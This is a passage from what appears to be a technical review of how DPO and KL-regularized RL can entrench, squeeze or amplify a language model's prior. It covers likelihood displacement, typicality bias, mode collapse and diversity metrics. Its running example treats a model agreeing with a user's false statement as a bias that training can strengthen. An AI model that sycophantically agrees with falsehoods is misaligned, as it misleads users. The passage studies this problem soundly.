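If giving easy pairs more weight entrenches leanings, the two copies' log-odds should move by more unequal amounts than they do under DPO. Researchers could also filter each copy's data using the other copy's difficulty scores. If the filter preserves existing leanings, this swap should weaken the effect. Sampling many answers to each prompt would show whether the answers also became less diverse.

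Researchers could also check this with less compute, without training a new final model. They could apply Selective DPO's difficulty scores to an existing dataset, find the pairs in which the chosen answer corrects the user, and count how many fall into the discarded half. If well over half do, the filter is removing the labels most likely to reduce sycophancy.

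## Where probability goes when a rejected answer is pushed down

Pair weights determine how strongly training pushes on a pair, but not where a rejected answer's lost probability goes. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so other answers, including ones no labeller compared, gain whatever the rejected answer loses. If most of the gain goes to the answer that was already most probable, training can strengthen a bias even when the labels are correct and come from outside the model.

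### One step on three answers

Suppose a user says something false, and a model agrees with probability 0.70, corrects the user politely with probability 0.25, and corrects the user rudely with probability 0.05. A labeller reasonably rejects the rude reply. For simplicity, we treat each of the three replies as a single choice and consider only the part of the update that pushes down the rejected one.

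The model gives each reply a score $z_i$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of reply $y$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for every other reply } i$$

With $\eta=1$, the rude reply's score falls by 0.95, while the scores for agreeing and for correcting politely rise by 0.70 and 0.25. The new probabilities are about 0.81 for agreeing, 0.18 for correcting politely and 0.01 for the rude reply. The polite correction has lost probability although no label rejected it, and agreement has gained more than the rude reply lost.

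In the exact solution to the training objective, two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other, but here the odds of agreement over polite correction rise from 2.8 to 4.4. In general, the step changes the log-odds between two untouched answers by $\eta(p_i-p_j)$, so the more probable answer always gains on the other, which is entrenchment in the strict sense. If the model had started at 0.25 for agreement and 0.70 for polite correction, the same label would have moved the log-odds equally far in the opposite direction.

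For a small step, an untouched answer gains probability only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y$$

The sum is the chance that two answers sampled from the model are the same. In the example the threshold is 0.505, and only agreement has a higher probability. The threshold is higher when the model concentrates on few answers and when the rejected answer is already unlikely. If the labeller had rejected agreement instead, the threshold would be negative and both other replies would gain probability. A step of size 1 would then leave agreement at 0.58 and the other two at 0.36 and 0.06.

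DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which can cancel the effect. If the polite correction is the chosen reply and each reply is a single token, the terms in $p_i$ cancel. The chosen score rises, the rejected score falls, and the other scores stay the same, which gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Longer answers share the same preceding text only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the upward and downward pushes act on predictions made from different text, so they no longer cancel exactly.

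### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that pushing down one class always raises the probability of the most likely remaining class, while the others may rise or fall. In a demonstration with 50 classes, they pushed down a class with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The most likely class gained probability and all the others lost it, including three that had been fairly likely. When they pushed down the most likely class instead, those three gained probability.

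The effect is strongest when the model's predictions are concentrated and the rejected answer is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in DPO, because supervised fine-tuning concentrates the predictions, and answers written by people or other models are often unlikely under the model being trained.

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. For 500 prompts, they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. All of these became less likely as DPO continued.

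The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the chosen answer, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. In one run, the sum of these log-probabilities over the answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Models that had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO also lost probability on the other answers faster, as the theory predicts.

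Ren and Sutherland conclude that DPO can "reinforce the prior bias" of the starting model. The measurements support a narrower claim. The rising total shows that predictions became more concentrated, but the top token at each position can change during training, so the total doesn't show that the tokens that were most likely at the start remained so. Many of these tokens also reflect grammar or phrasing, so a model can become more confident without becoming more biased in its opinions.

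As a remedy, they included the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning, so that these answers would be more likely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO on Qwen1.5-1.8B, the resulting model beat the one trained the usual way in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also pushes down low-scoring answers.

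### When the chosen answer loses probability

DPO only needs to widen the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can succeed while both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but the probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

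The harmful kind of shift occurred in an experiment with a single prompt and one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, but the lost probability went mostly to variants such as lower-case "yes".

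The three-answer example cannot produce this result, because it lets each score change independently. In a language model, a token's score is the inner product of the hidden state, which the network computes from the preceding text, and a vector belonging to that token. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which changes every token's score.

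In a simplified example, the vectors have only one coordinate, which measures negation, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is −1. Moving the hidden state by that amount lowers the score of "No" by 2 and the score of "Never" by 3, so the preferred "No" gains 1 on the rejected "Never". But the score of "Yes" rises by 2, a gain of 4 on "No", because the two negative answers have so much in common that the difference between them points towards the positive one.

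The same thing can happen when developers train a model to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers per unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates fell similarly on unseen prompts.

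These pairs came from the models' own samples, so the rejected answers were not especially unlikely, which should limit squeezing. Displacement still occurred, so sampling from the model does not prevent it. The chat models refused most requests before this training and far fewer after it, so the training did not entrench their initial lean. They may have reverted to habits from before their safety training, but the experiment did not test that.

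To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a similarity score from the hidden states. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

On UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the chosen answers' log-probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised term for the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

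Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, emphasize interactions between pairs more than Razin and colleagues do. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. After one step on many pairs, many of the chosen answers became less likely, which Kim, Bai and colleagues attribute partly to similarities in meaning between answers. The two studies are compatible because Razin and colleagues report the largest fall over a whole training run, not the effect of one step. Displacement can occur without interactions between pairs, though they can worsen it.

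### A shared shift that ranking losses barely penalize

In extreme cases, probability can collapse onto a token that the model previously almost never used. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trace this to a shift in the hidden states that is nearly the same for every position, prompt and answer. They measure it by subtracting the base model's hidden states from the trained model's and averaging the differences. Because the shift affects the chosen and rejected answers alike, a loss that compares the two barely penalizes it. In four collapsing runs, the shift alone lowered the log-probability of both answers by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3.

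In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B learned to rank lists of four driving decisions by the severity of their consequences. On unseen lists, it picked the best decision 99.5 per cent of the time. But 89 per cent of the probability that other tokens had lost went to a single meaningless token, "textt", and 96 per cent of the model's sampled answers were degenerate. The researchers repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original training budget. Twelve of these collapsed onto one token, and the other two cycled through forms of a word such as "crash".

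Interventions give strong evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores during generation reduced the collapsed model's degenerate answers from 100 per cent to zero on 60 prompts.

The result applies less directly to ordinary DPO. The main experiments used a loss similar to SimPO, but with $\beta$ mostly at 0.12, about a twentieth of SimPO's usual setting. With $\beta$ this small, the loss keeps widening the chosen answer's lead until it reaches about 42 nats per token. SimPO at its usual settings largely stops at a lead of 2.4 nats, and DPO largely stops at about 0.3 nats.

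DPO did not collapse on Llama-2 with three times the usual budget, and a separate reward model scored the DPO-trained model's answers higher than the base model's on about two thirds of prompts. SimPO collapsed at that budget when it updated all of a base model's parameters. It did not collapse when it started from a fine-tuned model, but tripling the budget cut its win rate against that model from 63 to 34 per cent. Adding a reference model to the main loss did not help, so DPO's protection seems to come from how soon it stops pushing rejected answers down.

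Li and colleagues prevent collapse by subtracting the shift from the hidden states when computing the loss on rejected answers. They also penalize the shift's size, its largest effects on token scores, or both. They tested the method on four base models at budgets where each had collapsed. No single token gained more than 20 per cent of the lost probability, at most about 12 per cent of samples were degenerate, and the models still ranked 94 to 96 per cent of unseen pairs correctly. At six times the original budget, the method was less reliable.

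This collapse is almost the reverse of squeezing, because training was overriding the prior. The base models had typically ranked the winning tokens 17 to 39 nats below their preferred ones. The study still bears on entrenchment because it adds to the evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to a model's answers. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen pairs best tended to have the lowest win rates against the base model (a correlation of −0.78).

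### Gating the push on unlikely answers

If squeezing comes from pushing down answers that are already unlikely, a natural remedy is to push them down less. DPO's pair weight does not do this reliably, because it starts at 0.5 however unlikely the rejected answer is. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) add in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that even when the model favours the chosen answer with 80 per cent confidence, the weight of 0.2 can be enough to cause squeezing.

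Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a gate

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(s-\tau)}}$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the rejected answer's tokens. At their settings, $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.10$, the gate is about 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.5 when it is 0.10 and 0.02 when it is 0.02. A second version bases the gate on the answer's least likely tokens instead of the average. Both versions also keep the loss from levelling off as early, which prolongs the pull on the chosen answer.

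For Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic-HH, the changes in log-probability were:

| Training | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| Gated DPO, average token | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +1.3 | −3.9 | +8.9 |

Gating reduced the margin but almost eliminated the damage to other answers. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which includes rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning, left the chosen answers 12.2 lower in the same setting. Gated training raised the chosen answers' likelihood in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Squeezing was less consistent. With ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH, the chosen answers' log-probability fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, so model size alone does not predict squeezing.

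The evidence that gating improves answers is weaker. Judge models rated the gated versions better in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts, so the sampling error is about nine percentage points. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar gate on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The model scored 89.6 per cent on MMBench, a test of image understanding, compared with 84.9 per cent with DPO, but their method also changed the supervised training stage.

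Gating reduces the downward push on rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability, whereas FocalPO discounts hard pairs. This difference matters for bias because, under gating, a rejected answer that is wrong but has high probability under the model still gets almost the full push.

### From concentrated probability to bias

Squeezing gives the prior an advantage that did not come from the labels, but none of these studies measured whether it makes a model more prejudiced or more inclined to agree with users. When Li and colleagues measured ordinary DPO on Llama-2, 77 to 80 per cent of the probability that tokens lost went to the base model's ten most likely tokens at the same position. This fits squeezing, but those tokens would also receive most of the lost probability if it were shared in proportion to the prior, which would preserve the model's leanings without strengthening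 them.

The three-reply example suggests that pairing a polite correction with a rejected rude one trains the model to be polite, but may also make it more likely to agree with the user. Agreement starts as the most likely reply, at 70 per cent. If it is the rejected reply and the polite correction is the chosen one, a step of size 1 lowers it to 26 per cent. To correct a bias, developers therefore need pairs in which the biased answer is the rejected one. The refusal experiment suggests that the chosen answer should also differ from it in substance.

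## How a taste for typical answers multiplies the prior

Squeezing is a side effect of gradient steps. In the exact solution to the training objective, answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, so the running example's 60 to 40 split in favour of a wrong answer would not change if raters had no preference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the solution as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, counted once, and the reward is the evidence.

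The model's prior counts more than once if raters prefer the answers that the model already found likely. People tend to like familiar text, and a model trained on human writing gives familiar text a high probability, so the raters' labels can favor the same answers as the prior.

### A reward that contains the prior

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this taste typicality bias and represent it as an extra term in the reward:

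$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's actual merit, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste. To simplify, they let the base model also serve as the reference model. Since $\exp(\alpha\log\pi/\beta)$ equals $\pi^{\alpha/\beta}$, the exact solution becomes

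$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6. If the two answers have equal merit, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^6$, or about 11.4, and the 60 to 40 split becomes 92 to 8.

This is the same case as the earlier example, which also ended at 92 per cent after 55 per cent of raters had preferred the wrong answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, prior odds of 1.5 add 0.2 to the reward, just enough for 55 per cent of raters to choose the more typical answer. A taste too weak for any one rater to notice can therefore have a large effect when $\beta$ is small.

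Strictly, this is amplification by the labels rather than entrenchment, because the same labels would raise the log-odds of typical answers just as much in a model with the opposite lean. But unlike ordinary labelling errors, which match a model's lean only by chance, typicality bias tends to match it on every question, because raters and models have learned from much the same culture.

In practice the reference is usually a fine-tuned model, so the solution contains $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\cdot\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\alpha/\beta}$ instead of the single power. Suppose SFT had brought the split to 50–50. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, preference training would bring the wrong answer back up to 88 per cent, so biased labels can restore a bias that an earlier stage had removed.

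### Measuring the bias

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and calculated how likely each answer was under two large base models. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating.

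The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When two answers were one standard deviation apart in typicality, the more typical one won about 59 per cent of the time. On all 28,283 pairs, after controlling for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

A looser check, which did not hold correctness fixed, covered four other preference datasets and five base models. The preferred answer was the more likely one under the base model 54 to 62 per cent of the time, though some of the excess over 50 per cent may reflect better answers. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, so the pattern is not confined to human raters.

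The estimates must be rescaled before they go into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of $L$ tokens, the exponent that matches their measurement is $1+\alpha/(\beta L)$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token one. At $\beta=0.001$, the 200-token exponent would be 3.9. The measured taste could therefore greatly sharpen the distribution over short answers, but for long ones it matters only when the penalty is very weak.

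The causal claim also lacks a direct test. Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse, where a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer. Their evidence is that raters have the bias and that tuned models are less varied, but they did not compare a model trained on the original labels with one trained on labels with the bias removed.

### Typical or merely clearer

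Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity. If raters choose the more probable answer because it is easier to follow, they are rewarding quality, and $\alpha$ overstates the bias.

Two studies give some reason to expect people to prefer typical answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of human-written and AI-written texts and found the AI-written one easier to read about 70 per cent of the time. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific passages that a language model had polished over the originals, most strongly for clarity and excitement, but disagreed about which seemed more trustworthy or authentic. Models usually assign high probability to model-written text, so typicality and readability overlap.

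According to the fluency theory reviewed in *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, things that are easy to process feel slightly pleasant, partly because ease signals that something is familiar or typical. Yet many of the original experiments made pictures easier to process by raising their contrast or showing them for longer, neither of which changes how typical the pictures are. *Neural processing of prototypicality and simplicity of product design* likewise treats typicality and simplicity as separate sources of ease.

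Asking labellers to compare two answers side by side may strengthen the effect. In *Everything's Relative*, Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015) showed 97 people line drawings of high or low visual clarity. Clear drawings always felt easier to process, but people liked them more only when they saw both kinds and could compare them. This result may not carry over from drawings to written answers.

Correctness is difficult to hold fixed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) raises the possibility that an assertive or complex style sways ratings of specific errors as well as overall preferences. If raters overrate the correctness of fluent answers, a typical answer with the same correctness rating as an unusual one may actually be less correct, and the estimate of $\alpha$ would then be too low.

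HelpSteer also includes coherence ratings, so a repeat of the analysis could match pairs on coherence too. A better test would separate wording from content, for example by having an editor make a common idea and a rare one equally plain before raters compare them. The distinction matters because a taste for common ideas would strengthen a model's opinions, while a taste for smooth sentences would only make its prose more uniform.

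### Asking for several answers at once

If training has made a model's default answer more likely without erasing the alternatives, a different prompt might recover them. Verbalized sampling means asking the model for several answers, typically five, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one stock joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes resembles the distribution learned in pretraining.

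When asked for a distribution over US states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus. When asked for one state at a time, models repeatedly named California and Texas. In creative writing, asking for a distribution of responses, called verbalized sampling, raised a measure of semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. On an open 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, verbalized sampling kept about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity in poems, compared with 24 per cent for ordinary prompting. Larger models gained more from the method.

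Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers, whether or not the prompt also asks for their probabilities. Human raters scored how different pairs of jokes were on a four-point scale, giving 1.83 under ordinary prompting, 2.93 when the model wrote a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling's advantage over a list was larger for poems (2.39 against 2.07).

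*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no advantage in asking a model for probabilities as well as all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the valid ones when asked for a list and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 per cent.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared how well models describe a distribution with how well they sample from it. When told to choose option A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls. Across five such tasks, single draws missed the target distribution by an average of 0.52, on a scale from zero (a perfect match) to one (the worst possible). Lists of examples and stated probabilities each missed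 by only 0.03.

The prompts stated the target, so the model could describe it by doing little more than copying. A test on 100 questions from US opinion surveys was harder because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Its error against the real results was 0.46 when it simulated respondents one at a time and 0.22 when it was asked once for the whole distribution. A model can therefore retain the prior in a form it can report, even when its ordinary answers no longer reflect it.

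### What the objective asks for

Typicality bias explains a loss of diversity by a flaw in the labels, whereas GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute it to the objective. They assume perfect optimization of a sufficiently flexible model and ask whether the best possible result is diverse, by which they mean that every high-reward answer has a high probability. They conclude that under common settings it often is not.

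They reach this conclusion in two cases. In the first, rewards differ slightly and $\beta$ is small. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, then at $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, that answer is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other at the optimum. In the second, the answers have equal rewards but one is much more likely under the reference model. The optimum keeps that ratio, so the rarer answer stays rare however high the shared reward is, and lowering $\beta$ does not change this.

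Only the first route involves sharpening. The second is preservation, in the sense used earlier, and it counts as collapse only if equally good answers should be equally likely. That requirement is reasonable for a search for new drug molecules, but less reasonable for a model that outputs "heart attack" more often than "myocardial infarction".

Changing the form of the penalty does not remove the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping the two models in the KL divergence, which many expect to protect diversity, also leaves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-penalized optimum cannot collapse, but only in the sense that every answer keeps a probability above zero, which could be as small as $10^{-43}$.

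GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. This went further than the theory predicts, since the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. When a model learns by gradient steps on its average reward, the log-odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

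$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward for outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same $a$, which stays positive as long as the model still makes mistakes, so the likelier of the two gains on the other. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and the correct half splits 60 to 40. If we treat the wrong answers as one outcome, the split reaches about 83 to 17 by the time errors have fallen to 1 per cent. A model that had leaned the other way would have moved just as far in the opposite direction, so this is entrenchment.

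A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model. Sinha and colleagues omit this effect from their equation, so their claim that the penalty makes no difference to the result is too strong. With a very small $\beta$, however, the effect may be too weak to matter within a normal training run.

### From a slim majority to near-unanimity

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want a model's answers to match raters' preferences in proportion, which is a different goal from diversity. If raters prefer apples to oranges 70 to 30, the model should too. But if 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and training maximizes reward with no penalty, the model gives that answer every time. The paper calls the near-disappearance of a minority preference "preference collapse".

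A KL penalty prevents this but makes the trained model depend on the prior. At $\beta=1$, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds, so they match the raters' odds exactly only if the reference model started at 50 to 50. If the reference model starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the common answer and 70 per cent of raters prefer the rarer one, the trained model still gives the common answer about 98 per cent of the time.

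The two collapse arguments thus apply at opposite settings. The exact solution gives these probabilities, in per cent, for an answer that starts at 60:

| Raters' preference | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 51 per cent prefer it | 61 | 69 | 99 |
| 51 per cent prefer the other | 59 | 50 | 3 |
| Typicality bias only, $\alpha=0.5$ | 65 | 92 | over 99.9 |

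A slim majority can agree or disagree with the prior, but under typicality bias it always agrees. The model's lean toward the answers the prior favors therefore grows at every setting.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by sampling two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and comparing their probabilities. One answer was often vastly more likely than the other, perhaps because the two differed in length. This is weaker evidence that minority views are lost than it appears, because the same view can be worded in many ways. Even if a model expresses two views equally often, a particular sentence expressing one can be far less likely than a particular sentence expressing the other.

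Matching the split in raters' preferences is also the wrong goal for questions of fact. If 55 per cent of raters recognize the right answer, a model that matched them would be wrong 45 per cent of the time. The argument for matching applies best to matters of taste and value, and it assumes that the reward model captures the split accurately.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r}$ and no longer depends on the prior. Since even gibberish has some reward, they keep the KL penalty for answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. The divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B at $\beta=1$, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. But the Llama model's entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, and its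 average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

### Rewards and pairs that favour rarer answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Their method, MARA, picks the likeliest good answer $z$ as an anchor and gives every answer $y$ above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The last term cancels the prior in the exact solution, so all answers above the threshold become equally likely. The term works like typicality bias in reverse, with $\alpha=-\beta$. On the task with two integers, the model learned in many runs to give 1 and 2 about equally often.

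The results for open-ended questions were less clear. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after training with a standard method, and 4.62 with a version of MARA that used the other form of the KL penalty. The version with the usual penalty reached 4.14, a gain within the margin of error. Neither version improved on the standard method in semantic diversity.

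Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its frequency among the current samples. Training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards, whatever the prior was. In a two-dimensional grid task with four equally good regions, this reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method requires a way to recognize when two outputs are the same outcome, which is easy for grid positions and hard for essays. Also, an answer with half the reward of the best one would still appear half as often.

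Another option is to keep the DPO loss and choose different pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which samples many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It uses the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the chosen answer and the most common of the low-scoring ones as the rejected answer. Rarity can be measured by the answer's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by using another model as a judge.

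One test asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random personas with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training it named more than 10 per cent of them Astrid. Every correctly formatted persona earned the same reward, so DivPO could pair a rare valid answer with a common valid one. In the online runs below, the model generated new pairs throughout training. The first column gives unique values as a share of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes, and both columns are in per cent:

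| Training | Unique values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| DPO | 20.4 | 99.3 |
| DPO, online | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 45.0 | 98.7 |
| DivPO, by word frequency, online | 54.1 | 99.8 |

A separate reward model gave all five about the same quality score. On a less structured task, listing five words for a story with a given title, one setting of DivPO produced 74.6 per cent more diversity than DPO, with a 6.4 per cent drop in quality. A stricter quality threshold reduced both the gain in diversity and the drop in quality.

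When DivPO defines rarity by probability, it tends to produce pairs that are hard by likelihood, meaning that the chosen answer is less likely under the model than the rejected one. Selective DPO does nearly the opposite, discarding the pairs that are hardest for models to learn. Rejecting common answers should also limit squeezing, which is worst when the rejected answer is already improbable. But the reward model still determines which answers count as good, so a typicality bias in its scores could exclude unusual answers before DivPO selects for rarity. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting such reward models to future work.

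*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys related methods, including one that directly rewards novelty and surprise, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on varied sets of valid answers. If data from the target population exist, ordinary supervised fine-tuning may be enough. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how similar a model's repeated answers were to each other with how similar different people's answers were. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do.

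On three opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 after fine-tuning on enough human answers. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with those below 1 belonging to models that were more varied than people, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the human distribution, so the gap must close as training succeeds. The usual preference objective has a different target, so collecting more preference labels does not close the gap.

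## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

Several of the mechanisms described so far make a model's answers more alike, but we can't predict from them how much variety a complete training pipeline removes. Some of the loss may occur during SFT, which usually comes before preference training. Researchers can locate the losses by sampling from the model after each stage. These losses don't necessarily reflect an entrenched prior, because a model can also become less varied by settling on an answer it rarely gave before.

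### Counting different answers

Researchers measure diversity by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing them. The simplest measures count distinct wording. One of these, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, counts the different sequences of one to five tokens and divides by the number expected from random draws, so that long answers don't score higher just because of their length.

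Answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Other measures therefore convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers $e_i$ that lies close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. For $K$ answers, the average distance in meaning is

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. It arranges them in a $K\times K$ table, divides by $K$ and takes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one:

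$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Suppose 16 answers fall into two unrelated kinds, with identical answers within each kind. If eight belong to each, $D$ is 0.53 and $V$ is 2. If 15 belong to one kind and one to the other, $D$ drops to 0.13 and $V$ to 1.26.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) proposes a measure of variety that needs no embeddings. A base model processes the answers one after another, and if the earlier answers make the last one easier to predict, the answers have something in common. To stop random text from counting as diverse, the score is also higher for answers that are plausible under the base model. The measure can detect a shared template that embeddings miss. But on one benchmark with human-written answers, it separated varied from repetitive sets with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for an embedding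 measure.

All these measures describe how many different answers a model gives, not which ones it favours. A model that gives the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent is as diverse as a model with the opposite split.

### Three routes from one base model

The most detailed stage-by-stage study is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, in which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers trained the base model further in three ways. The Think models reason at length before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

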